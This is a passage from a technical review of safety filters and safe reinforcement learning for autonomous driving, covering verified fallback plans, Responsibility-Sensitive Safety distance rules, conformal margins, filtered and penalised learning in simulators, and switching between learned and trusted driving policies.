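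In each planning cycle, the software finds the last moment on the intended path at which a safe escape still exists. It plans an escape from that point, by braking if possible and otherwise by swerving into another lane. If it succeeds, the car may drive the path up to that point. If it fails, the car follows the previous cycle's plan, including the escape at its end. The proof that this keeps the car safe is by induction. The car starts at a standstill, which is safe. If it has an approved plan in one cycle, in the next it either gets a new one or completes the old one, and both are safe.

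Pek and Althoff tested this on a BMW with a malicious planner, which aimed for random speeds and swerved from side to side. An exploring policy is unlikely to behave worse. The car stayed safe in all 127 of their driving experiments, although the obstacles were foam dummies or simulated vehicles. *SanDRA* (2025) applies a similar check to driving decisions made by a large language model.

The proof establishes "legal safety". *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* defines this as never causing an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. The car can still be in a collision. For example, the planner normally ignores vehicles behind the car in its own lane, because the law requires them to keep their distance. If the car makes an emergency stop and a tailgater runs into it, the guarantee still holds, although the passengers may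 be hurt. The guarantee also holds if another driver runs a red light and hits the car. The prediction software can adjust to a road user who breaks the rules, but predictions that assume legal behaviour cannot cover every case in which someone breaks them for the first time.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

No safety filter can guarantee that a car will never be in a collision. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car surrounded by others on a busy motorway. If one of them swerves into it, the car can do nothing to avoid the collision, and it could rule out this risk only by staying parked. The paper, from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, instead proposes *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), which turns the legal duty of care into distance rules so that a car never causes an accident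 and can compensate for reasonable mistakes by others.

The basic rule says how far to stay behind the car in front. It assumes that the car in front brakes as hard as it can, and that the car behind keeps accelerating until it reacts and then brakes at some guaranteed minimum rate. The distance is

d = v_r·τ + ½·a·τ² + (v_r + a·τ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max),

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, τ is the rear car's response time and a its maximum acceleration. The rear car brakes at b_min or more, and the front car at b_max or less. The first three terms are how far the rear car travels before it stops, and the last is how far the front car travels.

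Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, with τ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car must then stay about 40 metres behind. If it gets closer, it must start braking within the response time and keep braking until the distance is safe again. The proof that it never hits the car in front also uses induction, from one safe moment to the next. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to check the rules for driving in a line.

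A filter can use the formula to limit how much a learning policy may accelerate. The policy's freedom then depends on the constants. If the designers assume that the front car could stop instantly, the last term disappears and the distance rises to 65 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that the car would then be treating everything ahead as stationary, and traffic could not flow normally. They want regulators to set the constants.

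Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that the safe-distance formula can miss collisions when the rear car has the better brakes, because it compares only where the two cars come to rest. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s when the front car starts braking at 4 m/s², and the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² after a half-second delay. The formula gives a safe distance of zero, but the rear car closes in by a metre before it slows to the front car's speed, even if it does not accelerate during the delay. Koopman and colleagues added a term for such cases.

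Koopman and colleagues also showed how much the constants vary. Friction, slope, bends, worn brakes and tyre pressure all affect how well a car can stop. If a slippery road cuts the rear car's guaranteed braking to 2 m/s², the 40 metres in the first example become 95. A car that always allowed for an icy hill would be safe, but few people would want to use it. They therefore suggest dividing driving conditions into small zones, each with its own constants and proof. The uncertainty is then whether the car has identified the right zone. In *VLM-CASE* (2026), a model that interprets images and text supplies the context for adjusting the safety limits, so safety depends partly on how accurately it interprets the scene.

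Pek and Althoff object that RSS relies on other drivers following common-sense rules, which they may not, and that it lacks a formal specification to check plans against. The first objection also applies to their own method, but less strongly, because their method accounts for every legal manoeuvre, not only reasonable ones.

### Where caution comes from

A safety filter does not have to limit a policy's final performance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy trained behind a perfect filter can perform as well as the best policy that is always safe. A perfect filter intervenes only when an action would take the car out of the largest set of states where it can stay safe forever, so it blocks only actions that no always-safe policy would take.

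One experiment tested safety filters on a simulated robot car among fixed obstacles. The first filter simulated each action followed by a fallback manoeuvre, and accepted the action only if the robot could then come to a stop. It allowed no safety violations in five training runs on each of two tasks, and the final reward matched or exceeded that of learning without a filter. On one task the robot also learned faster, probably because it wasted no time on crashes. A second filter relied on a neural network's estimate of what was safe, and it allowed some violations.

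Safety is harder to guarantee in traffic because stopping, which was always safe for the robot, is dangerous for a car in the middle of a junction. If other drivers may do anything, there may be no state from which a car can stay safe forever, as in the motorway example, so the theorem needs some assumption about how others behave. It also assumes that the world does not change. Exact methods for computing the perfect filter can handle at most about six continuous variables, but describing the positions, headings and speeds of two cars takes eight.

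Real filters therefore block some safe actions. Krasowski and colleagues point out that the actions a filter can verify are only a subset of the safe ones. The real loss of performance comes from blocking the other safe actions, which a filter may be unable to verify for several reasons.

One factor is the assumed error ε, because a larger error requires a wider safety margin. Suppose a car 2.17 metres wide, like Pek and Althoff's BMW, drives between two rows of parked cars 3.5 metres apart. With exact knowledge, its sideways position could vary by 1.33 metres. The barrier margin of 20 centimetres on each side reduces this range to 0.93 metres, and doubling ε doubles the margin and reduces the range to 0.53 metres. If ε reaches 6.7 centimetres per step, no safe position remains, and the car has to stay out of the street.

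Predicting further ahead makes the occupancy sets bigger, so more plans fail and the car must replan more often (*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, 2018). According to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (2022), control barrier functions usually exclude many safe states. Computing time also varies, since a crowded junction takes longer to analyse than an empty road. In *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gruber and Althoff produce a coarse, cautious answer first, then refine it if there is time.

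Pek and Althoff measured the combined effect on recordings of a human driving in and around Munich. On the drive with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks failed (1.64 percent). They judged 47 of these interventions justified, more than half of them because the human was following too closely. Of the 54 unjustified ones, 33 arose because the software did not know the right-of-way rules, 14 because the optimisation failed, and 7 because one car had driven off the map into a parking area. The longest unjustified intervention would have slowed the car by about 30 percent. This performance loss is small, but an exploring policy would test the limits much more often than an experienced human, who seldom does.

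The policy also gets no data from blocked actions, so it can only become as good as the filter permits. Further improvement requires a better filter. *Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate* (2025) describes a filter that learns the unknown parameters of the vehicle model during operation, so it can be less cautious than one that assumes the worst case. In other designs, the safety limit changes as the policy learns.

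### When the assumptions fail

An open environment is likely to break these assumptions sooner or later. All three constructions start from a description of the scene, which may be wrong. Pek and Althoff assume that the sensors detect every obstacle as soon as it comes into view. If the sensors miss a pedestrian, the software computes no occupancy set for that person and may approve a path straight through them. Wider margins around detected objects are little help.

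Errors in position are easier to deal with. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) uses learning to build a filter that allows for the difference between the estimated and true states. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) points out that the usual methods assume a fixed limit on perception errors, and adapts the filter when measurements look unlike the training data. However, a learned error limit is a prediction, and unfamiliar scenes, where the car needs it most, may also be where it is most often wrong.

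The simplest way to handle unexpected behaviour is to widen the safety margin, but a strong guarantee requires a very large margin. The intersection filter of Isele and colleagues assumes that other drivers follow a known distribution and are not trying to cause a crash. Their example uses a 15-metre margin and relies on the other driver to move up to 8 metres out of the way. The probability that this driver still breaches the margin is then at most 0.85 percent. Lowering that bound to 0.1 percent would require increasing the combined distance from 23 metres to 67. The true risk is probably far lower, because the inequality they use holds for almost any distribution, but proving this would require stronger assumptions about drivers.

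Intervening earlier is not always safer. In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025), stricter thresholds did not reliably reduce violations over 50 trials. The small sample is one likely reason. Another is that the stricter filter handed control to the backup policy in situations not covered in training.

*Conformal prediction* sets the margin from data instead. Engineers record how far other road users strayed from their predicted paths and choose a radius that covers most of these errors. With 99 recordings, the 95th smallest error gives a radius that will contain the next road user's path with at least 95 percent probability. This guarantee holds for any distribution of errors, provided the next case comes from the same distribution as the recordings. Reducing the probability of failure to at most 1 in 1,000 requires at least 999 recordings.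 *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (2026) applies this method to the model error in a barrier filter.

Rahaman (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, notes that such guarantees no longer hold once the environment changes, and uses a more robust version that allows for a difference between the data and reality. Another option is to adjust the threshold continually as new errors come in. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) tested this on a simulated car that steers by camera. The car committed up to seven times fewer violations than with a fixed threshold, but reached up to 30 percent fewer goals. Adaptive guarantees usually apply to the average over time, so they allow a run of failures just after a change.

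A self-evolving car can itself cause such a change by updating its policy, because recordings made with the old policy may no longer describe how people respond to the new one. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) widen the radius before each update in proportion to how much the policy changes. For example, if pedestrians strayed by up to 1.2 metres under the old policy and the update could shift their paths by at most another 0.3 metres, the new radius is 1.5 metres. The car then drives with the new policy, collects fresh data and recalculates the radius.

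The method worked in simulation, but it needs a cautious starting radius and a known limit on how strongly people react to a change in the car's driving. A pedestrian deciding whether to cross may have no such limit, because a slight change in the car's speed can reverse the decision. At 99 percent confidence, the formula also requires more than 920 runs after every update for a five percent risk, and about 2.3 million for a risk of one in a thousand. Filters that allow for every legal reaction do not need recalibration after each update, but their larger occupancy sets leave the policy less room to explore.

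## Simulation: fixed and adjustable limits on exploration

In a simulator, researchers can measure how much a safety filter reduces performance by also training the same car without one. They have tested three kinds of restraint in simulators: a reward function that penalizes danger, a filter with fixed limits, and a filter that loosens its limits when estimated risk is low.

### Penalties for danger

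Most simulated cars learn with penalties. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the open-source simulator CARLA, found that collision penalties are among the most common reward terms. A penalty is easy to add because it needs no model of the car or the traffic, but the car can still take actions that lead to a collision.

Reward design is hard to get right. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) compared several reward designs in training. One car, trained with a collision penalty and little other guidance, ended up almost stationary. Its collision rate was low, at 0.083, but it covered so little ground that its collisions per kilometre were extremely high. Another car's reward added up terms for speed, collisions, lane position and smooth steering. This car was the fastest of the baselines, at 25 km/h, and had 2.71 collisions per kilometre.

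Lagrangian relaxation sets the size of the penalty automatically. *MetaDrive* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021) compared it with a fixed penalty in a simulator that assembles random road layouts and scatters cones and broken-down vehicles on them. Each time step of a collision adds 1 to the cost, and the drive continues. A car trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm, and a fixed penalty reached its destination in 80 percent of test drives, at an average cost of 3.38. With the automatic penalty, the average cost fell to 1.90 and the success rate fell to 71 percent.

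The automatic penalty kept cost within the limit of 1 during training, but on unfamiliar roads the cost was almost twice the limit. With the fixed penalty, collisions peaked when the car was learning fastest.

*Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses two automatic penalties. The long-term penalty grows when the expected cost of a whole drive is too high. The short-term penalty grows when a neural network predicts that the car will enter an unsafe state within the next five steps. Simple rules define unsafe states by speed, heading and time to collision. The paper calls both penalties constraints, but neither blocks an action. The car can still take an action that the network rates as unsafe, and the penalty only makes it less likely to do so again.

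On 20 MetaDrive maps that it had not seen before, the car reached its destination in 91 percent of drives, compared with 71 percent for PPO, the unconstrained algorithm that the method builds on, and 63 percent for PPO with a single automatic penalty. Its average safety cost per drive was 1.31, compared with 15.25 for PPO and 2.56 for PPO with the penalty. Another algorithm, TRPO with a single penalty, had an average cost of 1.57. The standard deviation is about 1 for both 1.31 and 1.57, so the two methods are hard to tell apart on safety, but the TRPO car reached its destination in only 27 percent of drives.

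The second penalty therefore seems to have improved performance a lot without reducing safety, and the car learned faster than with plain PPO. But each unit of cost is a collision or a lane departure, and even the safest policy compared averaged more than one per drive, which is acceptable only in a simulator.

Designers can also derive the penalty from a safety filter. *Beyond Safety Filtering* (2026) bases it on a control barrier function and compares it with penalties for short distances and short times to collision, each of which needs two hand-set thresholds. It also measures how much each trained policy would still rely on a safety filter. This is a good test of any penalty because a policy that has learned to keep its distance should need few corrections.

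### A fixed filter

Yuan and colleagues took safety out of the reward. Their network chooses one of three lanes and is rewarded only for speed. A model predictive controller then looks for an acceleration that would keep the car within a *safe-driving envelope*, the free space between the surrounding vehicles. If it finds one, the car starts to change lanes. If it finds none, the filter masks the choice, the car stays in its lane, and the network learns that the attempt failed.

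In three-lane traffic moving at a steady 20 km/h, the car hit nothing and stayed on the road throughout training. It learned to overtake, and its average speed levelled off about 10 km/h above the traffic's. The same happened in traffic at 40 km/h. When the other vehicles' speeds varied between 20 and 50 km/h, the car's average speed fell at first but eventually reached about 57 km/h. With a working filter, early mistakes during exploration slowed the car but did not cause crashes.

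Yuan and colleagues did not train the same network without the filter, so their results can't show how much the filter reduced the car's speed. They did compare two planner settings, and the car learned more quickly and ended up driving slightly faster when it aimed to stay 15 metres behind the vehicle in front instead of 25. In traffic moving at 40 km/h, the car also drove faster when the other vehicles were more spread out, reaching 50 km/h when they were 80 metres apart and 55 km/h when they were 120 metres apart.

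A filter can also speed up learning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter* (2025) describes a planner for a car that drifts (slides through bends under control). With the filter, training converged sooner and the average reward was higher. Early in training, the filter corrected the planner heavily, but the car still strayed far enough from its path to end episodes early. Later, the planner's own choices were safer and the corrections shrank.

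### Scoring risk by planning time

A fixed filter applies the same rule on open and crowded roads. In *A Safe Self-evolution Algorithm for Autonomous Driving*, Yang and colleagues built a filter that adjusts according to a risk score.

The score is based on the idea that human drivers plan a long, smooth path on a clear road, but only the next moment or two when other vehicles are close. A shorter plan therefore indicates a riskier situation.

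To obtain such plans, Yang and colleagues trained a driving agent in CARLA with SAC. At each decision, the agent chooses a planning time T_c between 0.5 and 4 seconds, and the sideways position and speed the car should reach by then. A smooth curve connects the car's present state to that target. The agent is rewarded for speed and loses 50 points for a collision, with a smaller penalty for straying from the centre of the lane. The reward has no explicit risk term, but a short planning time lets the car respond faster, so it should be most useful when something is close.

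They then ran the trained driver in random traffic and collected 300,000 examples, each pairing a traffic situation with the T_c the driver chose. A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, learned to predict T_c from the positions and speeds of the car and the vehicles around it. The predicted T_c gives a risk score from 0 to 100 percent. The transformer also assigns each surrounding vehicle a weight, and the filter uses these weights to rank the vehicles by importance.

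No data from human drivers went into the score, so its resemblance to human judgement is an assumption. Yang and colleagues support it with example scenes in which the scores look reasonable, but they don't test whether high scores predict crashes. They also point out that risk depends on who is driving, because a skilled driver may be safe where a novice is not. Yet their score reflects the habits of the artificial driver, which no longer changes. A second policy does the driving and keeps learning, but the score doesn't adjust as that policy improves or deteriorates.

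### The safe critical acceleration

The second policy chooses a sideways position and an acceleration, and the filter checks both. The filter starts from a safe distance, S_safe, which in metres equals the car's speed in km/h. A car travelling at 43.2 km/h (12 m/s) should therefore keep 43.2 metres away from other vehicles.

Suppose a vehicle ahead is ΔS metres away and is travelling Δv faster than the car, at constant speed. If the car accelerates at a constant rate a for T_c seconds, the gap becomes

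ΔS + T_c·Δv − ½·a·T_c².

Setting this equal to S_safe and solving for a gives the *safe critical acceleration*,

a = 2(ΔS − S_safe + T_c·Δv)/T_c².

This is the most the car may accelerate. If it is negative, the car must brake at least that hard. T_c is now the time the car has to restore the safe distance, and the filter shortens it when the risk score is high.

A car travelling at 12 m/s, 30 metres behind a vehicle at the same speed, is 13.2 metres too close. With T_c at 4 seconds, the limit is 2 × (−13.2)/16 = −1.65 m/s², which is gentle braking. At 2 seconds it is −6.6 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop. A shorter T_c is much stricter here, as intended. However, the paper's settings limit braking to 2 m/s², and the formula reaches that value when T_c is about 3.6 seconds. Beyond that point, a higher risk score can't make the car brake harder.

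A gap of 50 metres reverses the effect. The gap is then 6.8 metres more than the safe distance, and the acceleration limit is +0.85 m/s² for a T_c of 4 seconds and +3.4 m/s² for a T_c of 2 seconds. The second limit has no effect, because the car can accelerate at no more than 2 m/s². At equal speeds, a shorter T_c is therefore stricter only inside the safe distance, and a higher risk score lets the car accelerate more outside it.

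If the speeds differ, a shorter T_c is stricter only when 2(ΔS − S_safe) + T_c·Δv is negative. For example, if the vehicle 50 metres ahead is 5 m/s slower than the car, the acceleration limit is −1.65 m/s² when T_c is 4 seconds but +3.6 m/s² when it is 1 second. Shortening T_c in a riskier scene can therefore let the car accelerate towards a slower vehicle when it would otherwise have to brake.

The long safe distance reduces this danger at lower speeds. A car travelling at 12 m/s and braking at 2 m/s² stops within 36 metres, so it can wait until the gap shrinks to the safe distance of 43.2 metres before braking and still stop in time, even behind a stationary vehicle. Above 14.4 m/s, the stopping distance is longer than the safe distance.

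For a vehicle behind the car, the same reasoning gives a minimum acceleration. When all three vehicles are travelling at 12 m/s, this minimum exceeds the maximum if the distances to the vehicles in front and behind add up to less than 86.4 metres. The filter then cancels any lane change. T_c doesn't affect this threshold, so a low risk score doesn't let the car enter gaps that a fixed filter would reject for the same reason.

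The printed formula for the risk score doesn't agree with the text. It reads

RQ = (T̂ − T_min)/(T_max − T_min) × 100%,

where T̂ is the predicted planning time, T_min is 0.5 seconds and T_max is 4 seconds. A relaxed scene with a predicted planning time of 4 seconds therefore gets a score of 100 percent, although the text says that long planning times mean *low* risk. The filter then converts the score back into a time with T_c = 4.0 − 0.035·RQ, which follows the text. Taken together, the two printed formulas would give the relaxed scene a T_c of 0.5 seconds and the most dangerous one 4 seconds.

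The first formula is probably a misprint for (T_max − T̂)/(T_max − T_min). With that correction, the two steps cancel out and T_c equals T̂. The filter then gives the car as much time to restore its distance as the artificial driver would have planned ahead.

Another oddity in the printed pseudocode is that it selects the vehicle ahead with the highest sum of acceleration limit and importance score, although only the lowest limit protects the car from all the vehicles ahead. The program used in the experiments may have differed from the printed version in both places.

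### What the adjustment gained

Yang and colleagues compared their filter with four fixed filters and with unfiltered SAC. The other vehicles travelled at 8 to 12 m/s on a three-lane road. "Application" is the stage after training.

| | Adjustable | Fixed, T_c = 1 s | Fixed, 3 s | Fixed, 5 s | Fixed, 7 s | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions, training | 0% | 0% | 2% | 3% | 0% | 49.7% |
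| Collisions, application | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 27.5% |
| Speed in m/s, training | 12.58 | 11.80 | 11.83 | 11.61 | 11.83 | 12.80 |
| Speed in m/s, application | 12.66 | 11.97 | 11.94 | 12.31 | 12.47 | 13.10 |
| Intervention rate, training | 2.7% | 5.6% | 5.3% | 5.4% | 6.2% | – |
| Intervention rate, application | 2.2% | 3.3% | 3.0% | 2.9% | 2.3% | – |

The results strongly support using some kind of filter. Without one, the car was less than 2 percent faster in training than with the adjustable filter, and it crashed in half of its runs.

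The case for adjusting the filter is weaker. During training, the adjustable filter intervened about half as often as the fixed ones, and the car was about 6 percent faster than with the best of them. But two of the four fixed filters also had no collisions during training, and all four had none in application. In application, the car was only 0.19 m/s slower with the 7-second filter than with the adjustable one, and the 7-second filter intervened almost as rarely. The table doesn't show how much results varied between runs, so a difference that small could be chance.

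The 7-second fixed filter intervened most during training, although by the paper's reasoning a longer T_c is looser and should have led to the fewest interventions. A possible reason is that, under the formula, a T_c of 7 seconds limits acceleration to 0.28 m/s² with 50 metres of clear road at equal speeds, so the filter holds the car back when it has room to speed up. A policy that is still exploring will keep hitting that limit, while a trained one may have learned to accelerate gently. The adjustable filter never sets T_c above 4 seconds, which may explain part of its advantage.

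A second test added pedestrians who crossed the road at random places and speeds. The adjustable filter again had no collisions. A fixed filter had a collision rate of 0.12 percent in training and no collisions in application. Three constrained learning methods without a filter had collision rates of 51.5 to 83.5 percent in training and 53 to 90 percent in application. Plain SAC, which has no safety constraint, had a rate of 41 percent in application, lower than all three.

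Methods designed for safety should not crash more often than one that ignores it, so these were probably badly trained. The three baselines (CPO, FOCOPS and TRPO with a Lagrangian penalty) learn only from new experience, while SAC reuses old experience and so needs much less data. In MetaDrive, Li and colleagues found that CPO reached its destination in only 21 percent of drives after 500,000 steps, while SAC with an automatic penalty did so in 71 percent. Its collision cost was a little over half that of SAC with a fixed penalty. A constrained version of SAC would have been a fairer baseline for Yang and colleagues' filter, which itself works with SAC.

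Changing a filter while the policy is learning can also cause problems. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested an adaptive filter on tasks other than driving. The filter learns how its surroundings behave and updates its limits accordingly. In most tasks, it allowed about as many violations as a filter given the true probabilities from the start. But in three of the tasks, updates to the filter temporarily worsened performance. A policy that has adapted to one set of limits may have to adapt again when they change.

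### Learning a second choice

When a filter blocks an action, the simplest way to choose another is to go down the policy's list of actions, from highest estimated value to lowest, and take the first that passes. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) kept the safety rule fixed and trained the car to choose better replacements.

The car has four actions: speed up, slow down, hold its speed or change lanes. The filter computes safe distances from the vehicles' braking limits and a reaction time, and a table lists which actions are allowed in each situation. Eleven networks choose the actions. One can choose any of the four, four each lack one action, and six can choose between only two. If the filter blocks the first network's choice, the car uses a network that lacks that action. If that network's choice is also blocked, the car uses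 one that lacks both. Each network trains on the situations in which the car used its choice, so some networks specialise in cases where the first network's choice is unsafe.

In ordinary two-lane traffic, the eleven networks performed little better than the simple method. Neither had a collision in training or in 100 test drives, and their average rewards were 218 and 213, respectively. The car crashed in every training episode without a filter and in about one in ten with a Lagrangian penalty.

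The extra networks helped more at a motorway exit, where the car has to change lanes in time. With them, the car took the exit in 80 percent of attempts, compared with 42 percent for the simple method and none with the Lagrangian penalty. A filter that only blocks actions can keep a car safe but leave it unable to complete its task.

Yan and colleagues also simulated hostile traffic, in which a vehicle in the next lane would force its way over when the car came close, with a probability of up to one in nine. The simple method now crashed in 62 percent of two-lane test drives and the eleven networks in 7.1 percent. On a road with more lanes, the eleven networks crashed in 13.4 percent of drives. They had trained in the hostile two-lane traffic without a collision, and the paper doesn't explain why they crashed in testing.

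The table of allowed actions shows one way the filter can fail. If the vehicles in front and behind are both too close and the next lane is blocked, the only allowed action is to hold the current speed. This action is listed as safe, but it is a default for when no action is safe.

### What simulated traffic leaves out

The forced lane changes show that a record of zero collisions depends on how the other vehicles behave. In most of these experiments, they follow simple rules, such as keeping a set distance from the vehicle in front. Hu and colleagues' careful policy had a higher collision cost than a rival method at roundabouts and intersections, because these rule-following vehicles ran into it while it waited to give way. A human driver would usually have noticed the waiting car and braked. Simulated traffic can therefore make cautious driving look more dangerous than it is, or bold driving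 look safer if the other vehicles always yield.

MetaDrive has no pedestrians or cyclists, and Yuan and colleagues simulated only vehicles. Simulated speeds can also be unrealistic. On the "highway" used by Yan and colleagues, traffic starts at 5 to 6 m/s and the learning car is limited to 10 m/s (36 km/h). Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so results at 36 km/h are weak evidence about driving at 110 km/h.

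Yan and colleagues also give the cars perfect information, reading the position and speed of every vehicle directly from the simulator. Their only sensor detects collisions. Real measurements contain errors and arrive late. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on safe autonomous systems, develops filters that can handle delayed observations and tests them in CARLA.

Errors in measuring the gap would affect the safe critical acceleration most in dangerous scenes, because the formula multiplies the gap by 2/T_c² and T_c is shortest there. In the scenes the filter rates as safest, T_c is 4 seconds, and misjudging the gap by one metre shifts the limit by 0.125 m/s², which a passenger would hardly notice. In the scenes it rates as most dangerous, T_c is 0.5 seconds, and the same error shifts the limit by 8 m/s², 64 times as much and enough to turn full acceleration into full braking.

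Yang and colleagues also tested their policy in a real car, on a 430-metre stretch of road at Tongji University's closed test site. The car drove there and in the simulator at the same time, changing lanes to overtake vehicles that existed only in the simulator. This is a sensible way to test a new policy without endangering anyone, and it showed that a real car could carry out the policy's commands. But the car didn't have to detect the other vehicles with its own sensors, and their behaviour was still simulated. The paper reports the car's speed, steering and acceleration but not the number of runs, so readers can't estimate a crash rate from it.

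Even in the simulator, the car drove a modest distance. The paper's settings list a million training steps of a tenth of a second each, which is about 28 hours of driving, or about 1,260 kilometres at the average speed. If the car had no collisions over that distance, its true collision rate could still be as high as one every 420 kilometres.

More simulation would narrow that range, but only for simulated traffic. Li and colleagues trained cars on growing numbers of randomly generated maps, then tested them on scenarios from Waymo's recorded driving. The additional maps made the cars better at driving on new generated maps, but the cars improved in the Waymo scenarios only when Li and colleagues replaced some of the generated maps with real ones.

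## Simulation: switching between a learned and a trusted policy

A safety filter checks each of a learned policy's actions against a model of danger. Another approach compares the whole policy with a trusted one, usually older or rule-based. The car carries both and uses the learned policy only where the evidence suggests it drives better. This requires no formula for a safe distance, but it does require a reliable way to tell which policy is better in a given situation.

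Cao, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-aware reinforcement learning for self-driving cars*, let the learned policy drive only when the rule-based policy seems to be performing poorly and confidence in the learned policy is high. They calculated confidence with the central limit theorem, which gives how far an average of recorded results is likely to be from the true average.

Suppose the trusted policy completes 80 percent of turns of a certain kind, and the learned policy has completed 18 out of 20. The learned policy's observed success rate is 90 percent, with a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/20), or 6.7 percentage points. The 95 percent lower confidence bound on its true rate is 1.645 standard errors below 90 percent, or 79 percent. This is below 80 percent, so the trusted policy keeps control. After 90 successes in 100 turns, the lower bound is 85 percent and the learned policy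 takes over.

This calculation is unreliable when failures are rare. After 20 successes in 20 turns, the estimated standard error is zero and the lower bound is 100 percent, although 20 turns are far too few to show that.

The combination did better than either policy alone at a simulated two-lane roundabout. According to Yang and colleagues, a later method by Cao and others, Trustworthy Improvement Reinforcement Learning, also combines learning with rules so that the car can improve without losing performance.

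### Ten estimates instead of one

The same group, at Tsinghua University in Beijing, later replaced the formula with an ensemble, a set of networks that all learn the same task. In *Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2023) trained ten networks to estimate the return of each action. The networks start from different random weights, and each trains on a different random sample of the data (bootstrapping). Their estimates converge where data are plentiful, so they differ most where data are scarce.

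At each step, the car takes the learned policy's action only if three conditions hold:

1. The average of the ten estimates is at least as high for this action as for the trusted policy's action.
2. The share of networks that rate it higher is above a threshold.
3. The networks have trained on both actions in this situation a minimum number of times.

Otherwise it takes the trusted policy's action.

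The comparison covers one action at a time, but it can keep the car from doing worse than the trusted policy over a whole drive. The networks estimate the return from taking an action now and following the trusted policy afterwards. If the estimates are right, departing from the trusted policy once does not lower the return. The same holds at each later step, so by induction the combination is at least as good as the trusted policy.

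Errors in the estimates add up. If the estimates for the learned action are too high by 0.001 at each step, the total loss over a ten-second turn can reach 0.08, given ten decisions per second and the paper's discount factor of 0.995. A completed turn is worth at most 1.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on unprotected left turns at a T-junction in CARLA. The trusted policy was a planner that generates a few paths, uses a simple model to predict where the other vehicles will go, and picks the best path without a predicted collision, or brakes if there is none. They saved the learned policy at various stages of training and ran 1,000 attempts with each version. The learned policy alone did worse than the planner until about 120,000 training steps. The two combined beat the planner at every stage, with a success rate that rose from 67.2 to 94.8 percent.

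In one run, the learned policy was about to accelerate into the path of a turning car. The networks had no training data for the situation, and their estimates varied almost four times as much as they had 0.2 seconds earlier. The trusted policy took over and braked almost to a standstill. About 0.4 seconds later the learned policy resumed and completed the turn.

However, "better" here means more completed turns, not necessarily fewer crashes. An attempt fails if the car collides or stands still for about five seconds, and the reward is zero in both cases. A learned policy that replaced ten stalls with six completed turns and four crashes would count as an improvement. The success rate doesn't show whether the remaining 5.2 percent of failures are stalls or crashes.

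The third condition is also weaker than it looks, because it counts how often the networks have trained on a situation, and Zhou and colleagues note that they may train on a single recorded experience many times. A lucky turn that the car made only once could therefore count as well-tested. On average, eight of the ten networks would have trained on it, and they would probably all rate it highly. Bootstrapping doesn't help, because selecting from the data can't add a crash that isn't there.

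Stricter conditions can also lower the success rate. When Zhou and colleagues raised the required share of networks above 0.4, the learned policy drove less and the rate fell. Requiring more than about 80 rounds of training on a situation could also reduce the rate.

### What "guaranteed continuous improvement" means

The best-known method from this group is dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning. *Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) presents it as a way to guarantee that more training always improves or at least maintains the car's performance. Ordinary reinforcement learning has no such guarantee, since more data can make a policy worse. The confidence-aware method learns from data that the car collects while driving and needs no long training beforehand.

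Cao and colleagues tested the method in simulation and on an experimental vehicle, and report that it matched or outperformed the default driving policy at every stage. According to Xinhua's *Chinese scientists develop new method to guarantee self-driving safety*, performance in the tests kept improving as the car drove further, and vehicles at the 2022 Beijing Winter Olympics used the technology. Xinhua gives no distances, crash counts or takeover rates, so the Olympic trial shows that the method can run on a real vehicle but provides little evidence about its safety.

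A switching rule of this kind needs a cautious estimate of how well each policy would do. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamically Conservative Self-Driving Planner for Long-Tail Cases*, use a worst-case value, which the policy's true value should exceed with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is small. Their planner works as follows:

1. It trains several models of how the surrounding traffic moves, each on a different random selection of recorded driving.
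2. It simulates each candidate policy in each model and adds up the rewards. The candidates range from efficient to very cautious.
3. It takes the lowest total for each candidate as that candidate's worst-case value.
4. It drives with the candidate whose worst-case value is highest.

Suppose five models value a quick turn at 0.95, 0.94, 0.96, 0.93 and 0.60, and all five value a cautious turn at 0.80. The quick turn has the higher average, 0.88, but its worst-case value is 0.60, below the cautious turn's 0.80, so the planner makes the cautious turn. If more data raise the fifth model's estimate for the quick turn to about the same level as the others, the planner will switch to the quick turn. In CARLA, the planner avoided potential collisions in rare situations by driving cautiously, without reducing its average speed in ordinary ones.

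The ten-network method had to explore in a simulator to get evidence about new actions. A model of traffic, learned separately from the car's own actions, can instead use recordings of the trusted policy to predict the results of actions the car has never taken. But if the trusted policy always waits at busy junctions, its recordings contain few examples of how drivers react when the car pulls out.

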